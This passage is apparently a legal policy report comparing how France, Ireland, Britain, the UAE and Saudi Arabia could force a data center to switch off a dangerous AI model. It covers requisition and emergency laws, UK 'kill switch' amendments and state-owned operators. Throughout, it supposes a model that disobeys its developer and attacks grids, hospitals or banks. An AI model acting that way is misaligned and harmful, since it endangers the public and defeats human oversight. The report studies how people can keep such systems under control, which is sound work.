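France gives much of its emergency power to prefects, who represent the central government in each department. When public order or safety urgently requires it and a prefect's ordinary means are no longer enough, the prefect can use the local government code to requisition any property or service, call up the people needed to run it, and order any useful measure until the threat ends. If the recipient refuses, the prefect can have someone else carry out the measures. Refusal is a crime punishable by up to six months in prison and a fine of €10,000.

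The words "any useful measure" are broad enough to include shutting down servers in a data center near Paris or Marseille. An order needs written reasons but no judge's approval. Prefects also take instructions from the government, so ministers would not have the difficulty US officials have in persuading a governor to act.

A court can intervene just as quickly. During the 2010 strikes over pensions, a prefect requisitioned workers at the Grandpuits refinery east of Paris. On 22 October a judge suspended the order because it covered so many staff that it effectively ended the strike. The prefect issued a narrower order that evening. Five days later the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, refused to suspend a requisition at another fuel site, which was meant to supply Paris's main airport and emergency vehicles. An order limited to one developer's racks would also be more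 likely to survive a court challenge than one that closed the whole building.

France's Defense Code grants broader powers against national threats. Since a 2023 reform, the Council of Ministers can authorize the requisition of people, companies, property and services by decree if there is a present or foreseeable threat to activities essential to the life of the nation, to the population, to French territory or to the country's institutions. A requisition is lawful only if no other adequate means is available in time, and it must end when it is no longer needed. The Council normally meets weekly but can meet sooner, so it could issue a decree within a day.

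A different part of the Defense Code would let officials stop an attack without the data center's cooperation. When a cyberattack threatens the nation's military or economic strength, security or ability to survive, state services may enter the computer systems it comes from and neutralize the attack's effects. The prime minister sets the conditions. This power could apply to an AI model attacking the French grid, but government hackers would have to break into the developer's servers, and the law mentions ending an attack's effects, not permanently shutting down its source.

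### The TikTok block in New Caledonia

Under France's 1955 state of emergency law, the Council of Ministers can declare an emergency when serious breaches of public order create an imminent danger, or after an event grave enough to count as a public calamity. The emergency lasts 12 days unless parliament extends it. The law allows officials to close theaters, bars and meeting places and to search buildings, but it does not clearly allow them to close a data center. The interior minister can interrupt an online service only if it incites or glorifies terrorism.

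In May 2024 the government went beyond that limit. Riots had broken out in New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific, over a plan to change who could vote there. As the government declared an emergency, Prime Minister Gabriel Attal ordered TikTok blocked throughout the territory, saying that rioters were using it to spread violence. A single public company ran the local network, so it could easily block the app there while TikTok's own servers kept running.

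Civil liberties groups asked the Conseil d'État for urgent relief. A judge refused on 23 May, finding that they had not shown enough urgency. The government lifted the block about two weeks after it began.

In its full ruling on 1 April 2025, the Conseil d'État annulled the decision to impose the block, but it did not hold that the government needed a statute. Under the ruling, the prime minister may temporarily interrupt an online service in exceptional circumstances if events make this indispensable, no less restrictive technical measure is immediately available, and the interruption lasts only as long as officials need to find such a measure and put it in place. Attal had blocked the whole service indefinitely without first showing that a narrower step, such as disabling some of its functions, was impossible.

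The ruling gives French officials a legal basis for acting in an AI emergency that no statute covers. They could order a model offline for two days while engineers worked out how to remove its access to outside networks, then let it resume without that access. An order with no end date would have the same flaw as Attal's. A later court victory may also do little for the company, since this ruling came more than ten months after TikTok was back.

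### Ireland's missing power

Ireland has no general law for closing a data center in an emergency, although its many data centers used 22% of the country's metered electricity in 2024. In an emergency, the constitution mainly protects certain laws from constitutional challenge, though it is sometimes described as giving the government emergency powers. To be protected, a law must be passed by parliament expressly to secure public safety and preserve the state in time of war or armed rebellion. War includes a conflict in which Ireland is not taking part, if both houses of parliament resolve that the conflict has created a national emergency affecting the state's vital interests.

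Such resolutions were in force from 1939 to 1995, first because of the Second World War and later the conflict in Northern Ireland. An AI model attacking computers would hardly count as an armed conflict unless a foreign state was using it as a weapon. The government can act without a new law only during an actual invasion, when it may take whatever steps it considers necessary to protect the state.

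Ireland's parliament can instead pass an ordinary law quickly. On the evening of 6 February 2013, the government introduced a bill to liquidate IBRC, the state-owned successor to the failed Anglo Irish Bank. Both houses passed it overnight, and the president signed it the next morning. A law to halt an AI model could pass as quickly, but the government would need a workable draft, and the law would have to respect the constitution's protection of property.

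The courts are the other fast route. The Attorney General can ask the High Court for an urgent injunction to protect the public, without the developer present. In May 2021, six days after criminals disabled the health service's computers, the High Court barred unknown people from publishing the stolen data. Police can also get a warrant under a 2017 computer crime law to search a building and operate the computers inside. These powers would be useful against a model that was breaking into other systems, but much harder to apply to one that officials only feared could cause harm.

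Ireland's rules on electricity connections, like the Texas law on large loads, do not let officials disconnect a data center because of the software it runs. In 2021 the energy regulator told grid companies to consider whether a new data center could generate its own power and reduce its demand during shortages. A stricter policy from December 2025 requires new large sites to provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match their demand. These conditions may make a shutdown harder, because new sites will be better able to run without the grid.

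### Limits that all four countries share

All four countries must follow the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty separate from EU law. Its first protocol protects property. An order to stop using servers would normally count as a control on the use of property. A state may impose such a control in the general interest if the order has a clear legal basis and strikes a fair balance between the public's needs and the owner's rights.

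Proportionality matters most in colocation, where an order can affect the wrong customers. In *Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights condemned a block on all of Google Sites, a web-hosting service, because Turkish authorities wanted to block only one site. The case concerned freedom of expression, but shutting a whole Frankfurt data center to stop one tenant's model would invite the same criticism. Officials would need to explain why cutting power to the developer's racks was not enough.

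The owner must also have a real chance to challenge the order. In *Capital Bank v. Bulgaria* (2005), the court found a violation after Bulgaria's central bank withdrew a bank's licence and judges refused to examine whether the bank was insolvent. A government may be able to postpone the hearing in an emergency, but courts must still be able to review its finding of danger. This would be difficult for a government whose case against an AI model rested on secret intelligence from the United States.

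The usual remedies are quick, but in each country the shutdown would normally continue until a judge stopped it.

| Country | How an owner could seek urgent relief | Who may receive compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Object to the ministry and ask an administrative judge to suspend the order | Holders who suffer a loss because of an order under the Goods Availability Act |
| Germany (Hesse) | Ask the administrative court to suspend the police order | Mainly people who did not cause the danger |
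| France | Ask an administrative judge to protect a fundamental freedom, with a ruling due within 48 hours | People subject to a prefect's requisition, for direct and certain material costs |
| Ireland | Apply to the High Court for judicial review and a stay | No general emergency scheme; it depends on the law used |

Under the Convention, a state that takes ownership of property must normally pay an amount reasonably related to its value. It doesn't always have to pay for restricting the property's use, although not paying can make the burden on the owner unfair. As under US law, the building's operator and its other tenants would have a better claim to compensation than the developer, which gives officials another reason to leave the rest of the building running.

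## What can British ministers order?

British ministers could probably order the London building's operator to cut power to a dangerous AI model within a day, using emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. They would need evidence that the model threatened serious damage in the United Kingdom, and both Houses of Parliament would have to approve the regulations soon afterward. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let ministers give orders directly to many data center operators, but it was still in the House of Lords in late October 2026. The government had not taken up proposals to add an explicit shutdown power.

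### Emergency regulations

Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act lets the government make temporary law without asking Parliament first. It defines an emergency as one of three things:

- an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare in the United Kingdom or part of it
- an event or situation that threatens serious damage to the environment there
- war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security

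Damage to human welfare includes deaths, injuries and damage to property. It also includes disruption to health services, transport, communications, or supplies of money, food, water, energy or fuel. Disabling British hospitals or payment systems would qualify. The event can happen abroad, but it must threaten human welfare in the United Kingdom. Ministers would probably have no emergency to act on if the London copy of the model attacked only American targets, or if the model had disobeyed its developer but nothing suggested that serious damage would follow.

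The king normally makes emergency regulations on ministers' advice, through an Order in Council. If arranging one would cause serious delay, the prime minister, any secretary of state or a Treasury commissioner can make them instead. Whoever makes them must be satisfied that an emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur, that the regulations are necessary to prevent, control or limit its effects, and that the need is urgent.

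Ministers can pass the necessity test even when another law might be sufficient, if relying on that law would risk serious delay, if it might not be effective enough, or if finding out whether it applies would take too long. The last condition fits an AI emergency well, because lawyers could easily spend the first day arguing over which statute covers a data center.

The regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can do. They can ban activities, change other laws, and let officials requisition, confiscate or destroy property, with or without compensation. Ministers could therefore order the London operator to disconnect the developer's racks, and authorize engineers to enter the building if the operator refused. The regulations must be proportionate, and they cannot ban strikes, impose military service or amend the Human Rights Act. The longest prison sentence they can set for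 disobedience is three months.

### The timetable for the London site

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| First hours | Security officials examine the evidence while lawyers draft regulations |
| Same day | A minister signs the regulations, with a statement describing the emergency, and officials serve an order on the building's operator |
| As soon as reasonably practicable | A minister lays the regulations before Parliament; if Parliament is away, it must generally meet within five days |
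| Within seven days of laying | Both Houses approve the regulations, or they lapse |
| 30 days after signing | The regulations expire, though ministers can make new ones |

The Act sets no minimum time for the first two steps, and the operator could cut power to the racks in minutes. The government would spend most of the 24 hours establishing the danger and writing the regulations. No government appears to have used Part 2, so officials would have no earlier regulations to copy. In March 2020 ministers decided against using it for COVID-19, arguing that they had known about the problem early enough to pass ordinary legislation. A sudden AI attack would be closer to the kind of emergency the Act is meant for.

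British officials might not have to rely on the US government's claims about the model. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament on 12 October 2026 that Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical specialists and tests some leading models before release (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*). If the institute had already tested this model, it could assess the American evidence much faster. But Narayan also said the British government was still developing its plans for responding when AI agents cause serious harm.

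The developer or the operator could ask the High Court to suspend the regulations, and a judge can hear an urgent case the same day, but the servers would stay off until a judge intervened. Courts can strike down emergency regulations, even those that change an Act of Parliament, because the Human Rights Act treats them as secondary legislation.

Parliament could also pass a new law. On Saturday 12 April 2025, the government recalled both Houses to stop British Steel's Chinese owner from closing the blast furnaces at Scunthorpe. The Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act became law that evening. It lets ministers tell a steel company how to use its equipment and take control if the company refuses. A law to shut down servers, rather than keep furnaces running, could take the same form. The government would need a bill ready to introduce and enough members able to reach Westminster in time.

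### Powers over networks and electricity

Section 132 of the Communications Act 2003 may be the quickest existing way to isolate the London site. A secretary of state can require Ofcom, the communications regulator, to suspend or restrict a company's right to provide a network or service. The minister must have reasonable grounds to believe this is necessary for national security or to protect the public from a threat to its safety or health. The company can object afterward.

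This power needs no proclamation of war, unlike the US president's power over wire networks. Ministers could have Ofcom forbid each carrier to serve the building, or perhaps only the developer's connections within it. The model would keep running, and could stay online through any carrier that officials had missed. The section also covers "associated facilities", which might include the parts of a colocation building that house carriers' equipment, but probably not a tenant's AI servers.

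The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 gives ministers a broader but slower power. A secretary of state can give a telecommunications operator a national security notice requiring whatever steps the minister considers necessary, including steps to deal with an emergency. The Act's definition of an operator covers many cloud companies and arguably some colocation companies. But the minister must consult the operator first, and a senior judge must approve the notice. An operator that objects can ask for a review and generally does not have to comply until the review is over. A notice would therefore work best on an operator that was willing to help but wanted a legal order.

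The Energy Act 1976 lets ministers prohibit the production or use of electricity, so an order could cover a data center's backup generators as well as its grid supply. Ministers used a similar law for the three-day week of early 1974, when most businesses could use electricity on only three days a week. However, the emergency must affect fuel or electricity supplies, so ministers might be able to use the Act if an AI model attacked the grid but not if it attacked banks.

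### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The government introduced the bill in November 2025 to update cybersecurity rules that Britain had inherited from the European Union. The Commons passed it on 16 June 2026 and it reached the Lords the next day, according to UK Parliament's official record, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. The government was still amending it in late October, so its wording was not yet final.

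Under the bill, Ofcom would regulate data centers as essential services. According to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026), the bill would cover medium and large data centers that serve other companies, and very large ones that companies run for themselves. The original bill set the thresholds at 1 megawatt of computing capacity for the first group and 10 megawatts for the second. The bill would almost certainly cover the London building. It might also cover a large AI campus that a developer ran only for its own work, which the EU's cybersecurity directive leaves out.

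Clause 43 would let a secretary of state direct a regulated company to do or not do a particular thing. The minister would have to believe that an actual or threatened compromise of a computer system creates a risk to national security, and that the direction is necessary and proportionate. A direction could ban the use of a product or require the company to disable equipment. Neither Parliament nor a judge would have to approve it first. The original bill set the maximum penalty for disobedience at £17 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

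*House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reported in July that the government was disbanding its science and technology department. It would not matter much which department was in charge, because any secretary of state can normally use a power that a law gives to "the Secretary of State".

For a data center in London, clause 43 would have much the same limit as the German cybersecurity office's power over one in Frankfurt. It would clearly support an order to the building's operator only if the model had compromised the building's own systems. If the model was attacking a hospital elsewhere, the minister could at least direct the hospital to disconnect.

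In September the government proposed widening these powers, through amendments in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee*. Ministers could extend clause 43 to other companies whose work they considered essential to the economy or daily life, or to suppliers that such work depended on. In an urgent case they could do so at once, by regulations that would lapse after 28 days unless both Houses approved them. Ministers could probably add an AI developer this way if many British hospitals or banks used its model, though the developer in the test case would presumably ignore the direction.

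The amendments would also let ministers issue "vendor-related directions" ordering an essential company to stop using a supplier's product, even a foreign supplier's, and to keep the order secret if national security required it. Ministers could therefore order British banks to stop using a dangerous model wherever its servers were. But a vendor-related direction would be an awkward way to shut down the building's servers, because the developer in London is the building operator's customer, not its supplier.

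### Alex Sobel's new clause 12

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed a more explicit power in *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The campaign group ControlAI worked with him on it, according to the group's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. By 3 June the amendment had 11 other backers: seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives, one from Plaid Cymru and one independent.

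New clause 12 would have allowed regulations giving the secretary of state "last-resort powers" to shut down a data center or an AI system running in one. The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that the AI system had caused or contributed to a compromise of important computer systems. The compromise would also have had to create a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

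The clause would also require operators to install any equipment they needed to obey an order, keep a secure line to the government and hold regular drills. After a shutdown, they would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before restarting. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in each House. The High Court could confirm, change or cancel the measures, or order compensation.

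Sobel's wording left some gaps. It covered only AI systems available to a substantial number of people in the United Kingdom or to providers of essential services, so it would not cover a model that a developer ran in London only for its own staff or only for overseas customers. The clause made it an offense to neglect the preparations, and the power to enter premises and turn systems off was tied to that offense. It set out no express consequence for an operator that made every preparation and then refused the order.

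The clause would also have done less than its supporters hoped. It required a compromise caused by a system already in use, so ministers could not have used it to stop a training run that had not yet caused harm. Yet Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* quoted ControlAI's chief executive, Andrea Miotti, as saying it would help if the government believed someone was developing superintelligent AI in Britain.

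### The dispute over whether Britain needs it

MPs debated the clause on 16 June. Sobel argued that it would cost little because it would affect only a handful of data centers, some of which already had the equipment. Melanie Ward, another Labour MP, told the House that Britain had to be able to switch off dangerous AI systems and currently could not (Hansard 2026, the official record of debates). She overstated the gap, because ministers could use emergency regulations to switch them off. Sobel cited the Civil Contingencies Act as a precedent for strong powers in extreme cases.

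Narayan replied that the bill already gave ministers a backstop. A direction could, for instance, require a company to "cease using and isolate an AI model". He also defended the choice not to single out particular technologies, and said the bill's powers were meant to be proportionate and to give regulated companies stability.

But his example describes a company that uses a model, while Sobel's clause was aimed at the building where a model runs. Clause 43 might cover the building too, but only if ministers could connect the compromise to the operator's systems. The supporters also have a good practical argument, because the Civil Contingencies Act doesn't make operators install a switch or practice using it. If an operator had to learn during the emergency how to isolate one tenant, the shutdown might be slow even if the order came quickly.

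Sobel did not ask for a vote, but Narayan's reply left open the possibility of further talks. According to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, the Commons voted on three other proposals that day and rejected them all. It then passed the bill without a formal vote.

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, revived the idea in the Lords in September, after the summer's hacking incidents involving AI agents. He proposed emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems and data centers when national security was under threat. He called them a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (2026).

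ITPro also quoted Mark Boost, chief executive of the British cloud company Civo, who considered such powers necessary but only a partial solution. He argued that Britain's dependence on foreign technology companies already gives other governments a kill switch over British services. Civo would benefit if the government bought more British cloud computing, but his point is fair. Even if a British order shut down servers in London, British hospitals might still depend on a model running in Virginia.

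Clement-Jones separately proposed letting companies appeal to a tribunal against penalties for disobeying a direction. The tribunal would decide for itself whether the penalty was right, whereas judges reviewing a minister's decision mostly ask whether it was lawful. The company would not have to pay the penalty while it appealed. This would make it cheaper to resist a doubtful order, though the order would stay in force during the appeal.

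### The government's AI amendment

In an October statement, Narayan acknowledged that the bill might need to deal more directly with loss of control over AI. Narayan suggested reporting near misses, reducing AI risks that spread between organizations, and investigating incidents so that others could learn from them, but did not propose a shutdown power.

The government tabled an amendment a week later, on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it was meant to help officials understand how AI cybersecurity incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, described it more critically, as giving the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

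Inspection powers could still make a later shutdown faster, because officials who had already tested a model and knew where it ran would need less time to show that it was dangerous and to find the right building. But the government planned to consult industry and make further regulations before the new rules took full effect, so those rules would be little help in an emergency this winter.

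## What can Gulf governments order?

The United Arab Emirates could probably have the model at the Abu Dhabi site switched off within hours of deciding to. Companies close to the ruling family own or run many of the largest AI sites there, so officials might not need a statute. Saudi Arabia's king can also act very quickly, with few formal limits, so Washington's main difficulty would be persuading either government to act. Neither country has a law written for shutting down AI, and there is little public record of how either would use its emergency powers against a data center.

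### Seven rulers and one president

The UAE is a federation of seven emirates, each with a hereditary ruler. The rulers form the Federal Supreme Council, the country's highest authority. *The Constitution of The United Arab Emirates* requires the council's important decisions to have five votes, including those of Abu Dhabi and Dubai.

The UAE's federal government has sole charge of defense, telephone services, electricity and the country's security against internal and external threats. The emirates keep all powers the constitution does not give it, and each is supposed to maintain order on its own territory. Both levels of government could therefore have to deal with a dangerous model. This overlap should cause little delay in Abu Dhabi, because its ruler, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, is also president of the UAE. A halt in Dubai would more likely require the president and Dubai's ruler to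 agree.

The constitution protects private property, but the state may take it in the public interest if a law allows this and the owner receives fair compensation. Outright confiscation requires a court judgment.

### Martial law

The broadest written power is in the UAE's *Federal Law No. (11) of 2009 Concerning Martial Laws* (2009). It allows martial law in four situations:

- war, armed aggression, or signs that either is coming
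- turmoil at home or abroad that would probably spread into the country or severely affect its security, economy or politics
- a public disaster or epidemic
- a need to protect the armed forces and their supplies

A model that disabled hospitals in Abu Dhabi could cause a public disaster, and one that attacked banks around the world might count as turmoil abroad. But a model that had only acted against its developer's instructions would fit none of the four categories.

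The president proposes martial law, the Cabinet approves it and the Supreme Council ratifies it. The Council may let the president and Cabinet issue some urgent decrees in its absence, but the constitution does not let it delegate decrees on martial law. The decree must specify the area it covers, so the rulers could limit it to a single data center campus. It must also specify which civilian or military body will exercise the emergency powers.

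That body can temporarily take over any facility or company, forbid people to do particular things, or assign them tasks, as long as it compensates them. It could therefore order the operator's engineers to shut down the developer's servers, and send in soldiers or police if they refused. The law explicitly requires private companies to obey. It also permits any other measure the body considers appropriate for public security, so it would be hard to argue that a shutdown is outside the law.

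The penalties for disobedience are modest, at up to two years in prison and a fine of up to 100,000 dirhams (about $27,000). Martial law lasts up to six months, and the president can renew it by decree.

A company would have almost no way to challenge such an order while it lasted. The body running martial law appoints the judges of special martial courts. These courts do not accept civil claims, and nobody can appeal their judgments. The law provides for compensation to owners but does not specify where they should claim it.

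A separate law on general mobilization allows the confiscation of property and factories as a wartime measure, according to The National's *If the UAE came under attack*. It would suit an emergency caused by one company's software even less well than martial law does.

### Decrees and civil defense

Less drastically, the president and Cabinet can issue a decree with the force of law if the Supreme Council is in recess and the matter is urgent. They must send it to the Council within a week, and it normally loses its force if the Council rejects it. The UAE has used these decrees for routine business such as reorganizing its civil defense service, so officials know how to write them. A one-page decree ordering operators to stop a named model could be ready the same day. It would still have to comply with the constitution, including its property rules.

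Civil defense law used to offer a more direct route. The UAE's *Federal Law No. 23 of 2006 Concerning the Civil Defense* (2006) let the interior minister, who chaired the civil defense council, temporarily take property in an emergency. Its replacement, *Federal Decree-Law No. (35) of 2024* (2024), gave a similar power to the chairman of the National Emergency, Crisis and Disasters Management Authority (NCEMA). The chairman could use buildings, equipment and vehicles as far as civil defense required, in return for fair compensation.

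The power to take over private property under the UAE's 2024 law seems to have disappeared. *Federal Decree by Law No. (8) of 2025* (2025) repealed that law from 1 January 2026 and set up a new federal ambulance and civil defense authority. Its official English text contains no such power. Its definition of an emergency event includes man-made events that disrupt normal life, but the new authority's tasks are mostly planning, public warnings, rescue and ambulance services. Each emirate keeps whatever civil defense powers its own laws provide.

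The loss of the old power may matter less than it seems, because that power was for using property during a rescue. Officials would have had to stretch its meaning to have a building's servers turned off, as American officials would have to do with the Defense Production Act.

The UAE has closed businesses without martial law before. On 23 March 2020, NCEMA and the health ministry ordered shopping malls to close for two weeks because of COVID-19, with 48 hours' notice. The country already had a law on communicable diseases to support those measures, but it has no equivalent law on dangerous software.

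### The power cut of March 2026

Emirati officials have cut the power to a large data center at least once. On 1 March 2026, during Iran's attacks on the UAE, objects struck an Amazon data center and started a fire. The fire department shut off the building's electricity supply and generators, according to an Amazon notice quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*.

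This appears to have happened quickly. According to Khaleej Times' *Amazon data centre in UAE confirms fire incident, services impacted*, the objects hit at about 4:30 p.m. local time, and Amazon was reporting a power problem by 5:19 p.m. At 9:41 p.m. it was still waiting for permission to turn the power back on.

This is probably the clearest example from 2025 or 2026 of Gulf officials stopping a data center. They shut off the generators as well as the grid power, which an American order to a utility would not do. But they were fighting a fire, and any operator would want its power off while firefighters were spraying water near electrical equipment. The incident is therefore little evidence of whether officials could keep the power off because of what the computers were doing. No court appears to have reviewed the shutdown.

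If civil defense work causes damage, the 2025 decree-law gives the owner 60 days to claim compensation. A committee of experts then has 60 days to decide, and the chairman of the civil defense authority hears any objection.

### Networks, licences and free zones

Officials would find it much easier to isolate a data center in the UAE than in the United States. Two companies, e& and du, provide nearly all of the country's fixed internet connections, and a federal investment fund owns a majority of each. The federal telecom regulator, TDRA, licenses both and already has them block websites and apps. To isolate a data center, it would need to instruct only these two carriers, though a satellite link might keep a model running there online.

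In 2010 the UAE and Saudi Arabia used telecom licensing to put pressure on BlackBerry, a foreign technology company. On 1 August the Emirati regulator announced that it would suspend BlackBerry's messaging, email and web services from 11 October because the phones sent encrypted data abroad, beyond the reach of Emirati law. It dropped the plan three days before the deadline, saying that the services now complied. The Saudi regulator ordered carriers to suspend BlackBerry's messaging service from 6 August but relented within days. In both countries the threat was enough to make BlackBerry agree to terms, but BlackBerry wanted to keep its customers there, and an AI developer that has already defied Washington might care less about losing them.

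If the model was breaking into computers, Emirati prosecutors could also use a 2021 cybercrime law, which makes unauthorized access a crime and lets courts confiscate equipment used for it. As in Germany, the developer would reply that no person had intended the crime.

The UAE's financial free zones could delay a shutdown order. Abu Dhabi Global Market, a business district with its own English-language courts, applies English common law, and the Dubai International Financial Centre has a similar system. Companies across the country use these courts for their contracts. Federal civil and commercial laws do not apply inside the zones, but federal criminal law does. The constitution lets the federation decide how far to exempt the zones from federal law.

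A free-zone court could hear a claim that the operator had broken its contract with the developer, and perhaps order the operator to keep the servers on in the meantime. It would be much less likely to order this if the federal government had formally ordered the halt, since these courts have no obvious authority to overrule a federal security decision. Abu Dhabi's zone covers two islands in the city, so a large AI campus elsewhere in the emirate would be outside the zone even if its contracts fell under the zone's jurisdiction.

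In ordinary times, a company can sue the federal government in the federal courts. It cannot directly ask the Supreme Court to strike down a law, but the judge hearing its case can refer the question to that court. The constitution does not entitle the company to keep its model running while it waits for a ruling.

### The Saudi king's powers

Saudi Arabia's nearest equivalent to a constitution is its Basic Law of 1992. Article 62 lets the king take urgent measures against a danger to the country's safety or territory, its people's security and interests, or the work of state institutions. Measures that need to continue require legislation, which the king also approves. Article 61 lets him declare a state of emergency.

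Article 62 would suit a shutdown better than almost any statute in Europe or America. It covers any kind of danger, requires no vote or prior hearing, and does not limit which measures may be taken. Articles 18 and 19 protect private property in much the same way as the Emirati constitution does. They require fair compensation when property is taken in the public interest and allow confiscation only by court order.

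The Saudi king usually acts through royal orders, which can take effect the same day. On 4 November 2017, King Salman created an anti-corruption committee under his son, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, and let it arrest people, freeze accounts and seize assets regardless of other laws. Within hours the authorities were detaining princes, ministers and businessmen, many of them in a Riyadh luxury hotel. Most later reached financial settlements, and in January 2019 the government said it had recovered more than 400 billion riyals (over $100 billion). There was no public trial in which a court could test the committee's powers.

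A foreign company could challenge an ordinary government decision in Saudi Arabia's administrative courts, known as the Board of Grievances. But those courts cannot hear cases about acts of sovereignty, and an emergency royal order would very likely count as one. The state also does not publish every royal order, so a company might not be able to read the order that closed it.

The Communications, Space and Technology Commission (CST) has narrower powers. Companies that sell data center services must register with CST under rules that took effect in January 2024, and cloud providers must also register. The rules are mainly about reliability and customer protection. CST can order cloud providers to remove unlawful content, and officials might argue that a dangerous model counts as content. Withdrawing a company's registration would make it unlawful for the company to sell its services, but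 would not itself turn off the servers.

### The draft Global AI Hub Law

Saudi Arabia has also considered giving up some control over data centers on its soil. On 14 April 2025 CST published a draft Global AI Hub Law, which proposed "data embassies". Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) describes these as private data centers that would host a foreign entity's data, applications, infrastructure and services under the law of a foreign country.

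Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law had three kinds of hub. In a private hub, a foreign government alone would run the data center, according to DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025). In an extended hub, a company would run it under an arrangement between the Saudi and foreign governments. A virtual hub would let a provider in Saudi Arabia hold customers' content under the law of a chosen foreign country.

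The consultation closed on 14 May 2025, but the draft has not become law, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*. Saudi officials therefore keep their full powers over every data center in the country.

If the draft became law, it could help Washington more than Riyadh. EnterpriseAM, summarizing a Bloomberg report, noted that it might let the United States control computing power in Saudi data embassies and so keep advanced military AI from China. US officials might be able to order a halt in a hub under American law, but their statutes would have the same gaps there as in Virginia. Someone in Saudi Arabia would also still have to carry out an American court order.

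Saudi officials would probably lose the right to enter a hub and shut it down. Ashurst's *Saudi Arabia's Bold Move* compares the hubs to embassies, which it treats as part of the foreign country's territory. Embassy land in fact remains the host country's territory, but the host's officials may not enter without permission. The comparison suggests that in an emergency a Saudi government might cut the electricity and fibre links outside the fence, which it could do without entering the building.

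### When the state owns the operator

Officials may not need any of these laws if they control the company that runs the data center. An owner can tell the company's managers to turn off its machines without having to prove an emergency, publish a decree or wait for a vote.

Abu Dhabi's AI industry depends on a few closely connected companies. G42 develops AI and builds computing sites. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the president's brother and the UAE's national security adviser. G42 is a major shareholder in Khazna, the country's largest data center company, and Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs MGX, another Khazna investor. G42 is not a government department, and its shareholders include Microsoft. But as national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon would assess a warning about an AI model, and he could also call the company that runs the data center hosting it.

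In Saudi Arabia the link to the state is more formal. The Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, set up the AI company Humain in May 2025. Crown Prince Mohammed, who is also prime minister, chairs both. Computer Weekly reported that month that Nvidia would supply the fund with 18,000 advanced chips, the first step in a plan to install several hundred thousand within five years. The fund also has controlling stakes in the kingdom's biggest telecom company and the national electricity company. The crown prince could therefore influence the operator, network and power supply of a Humain data center without using his government powers.

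Ownership can also give a government control over data centers outside its legal jurisdiction. Khazna, for example, is planning a data center in Italy, which its shareholders could close even though an Emirati decree would not be binding there.

Control through ownership has weaknesses too. If a company shuts off a tenant only because its chairman told it to, it has no legal order to excuse the breach of contract, so a careful operator would want one. The owner may also have a financial interest in keeping the model running. MGX has a stake in OpenAI, for example, so the same people might own shares in both the developer and the data center.

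A state-linked company sometimes controls only part of a site. Under the plan OpenAI announced in May 2025 for a campus in Abu Dhabi, G42 would build the first data centers, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate them. G42 would have no more control over individual models than a colocation operator does. OpenAI still had not signed a lease there in September 2026, according to MSN's *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026).

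### What might hold them back

The contracts for a large AI campus are worth billions of dollars, and many let the parties take disputes to arbitrators outside the country. A tenant that lost its servers could win damages, but the ruling would probably come too late to get the servers back. Investment treaties offer a similar remedy. The United States has no such treaty with either country, but a developer might bring a claim through a subsidiary in a country that does, such as Britain, which has one with the UAE. These claims usually take years, and the tribunal would have to decide whether stopping a dangerous model was a legitimate use of state power.

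Both governments would probably worry more about their reputation, because they want foreign companies to trust them with expensive equipment. The war has already made that harder. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reported that Amazon said in September 2026 it could not restore data held only in one of its three UAE zones. A sudden closure on secret evidence would give investors another reason to build elsewhere.

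Agreements with Washington could discourage or encourage a shutdown, depending on what Washington wants. Microsoft's 2024 investment in G42 came with binding security assurances to the US and UAE governments. In May 2025 the White House said that the UAE had committed to align its national security rules with American ones. These commitments are mainly about keeping American technology away from China, and their detailed terms are not public. They would discourage Abu Dhabi from closing an American company's servers against Washington's wishes. In the test case, however, Washington wants the servers off, and the UAE depends on US licences for its next chips, so the relationship would favor a halt.

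### The Abu Dhabi site

In the test case a state-linked company operates the site, which makes the developer's refusal much less important than it is in Texas. The UAE would have four main ways to act:

| Route | Who must agree | Likely time after they agree | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction from the operator's owners | The people who control the company | Minutes to hours | The operator may owe the developer damages |
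| Cutting the internet connection | The telecom regulator and two carriers | Hours | The model keeps running |
| Decree-law | The president and Cabinet | About a day | The Supreme Council must approve it afterward |
| Martial law | The president, the Cabinet and at least five rulers | A day or more | It needs a war, disaster or similar crisis |

The times are estimates, since no Gulf government is known to have used any of these routes to stop an AI model. The best plan would probably combine the first and third routes. The owners could have the operator disconnect the developer's racks at once, and the president could issue a decree-law soon afterward to protect the operator and set a time limit.

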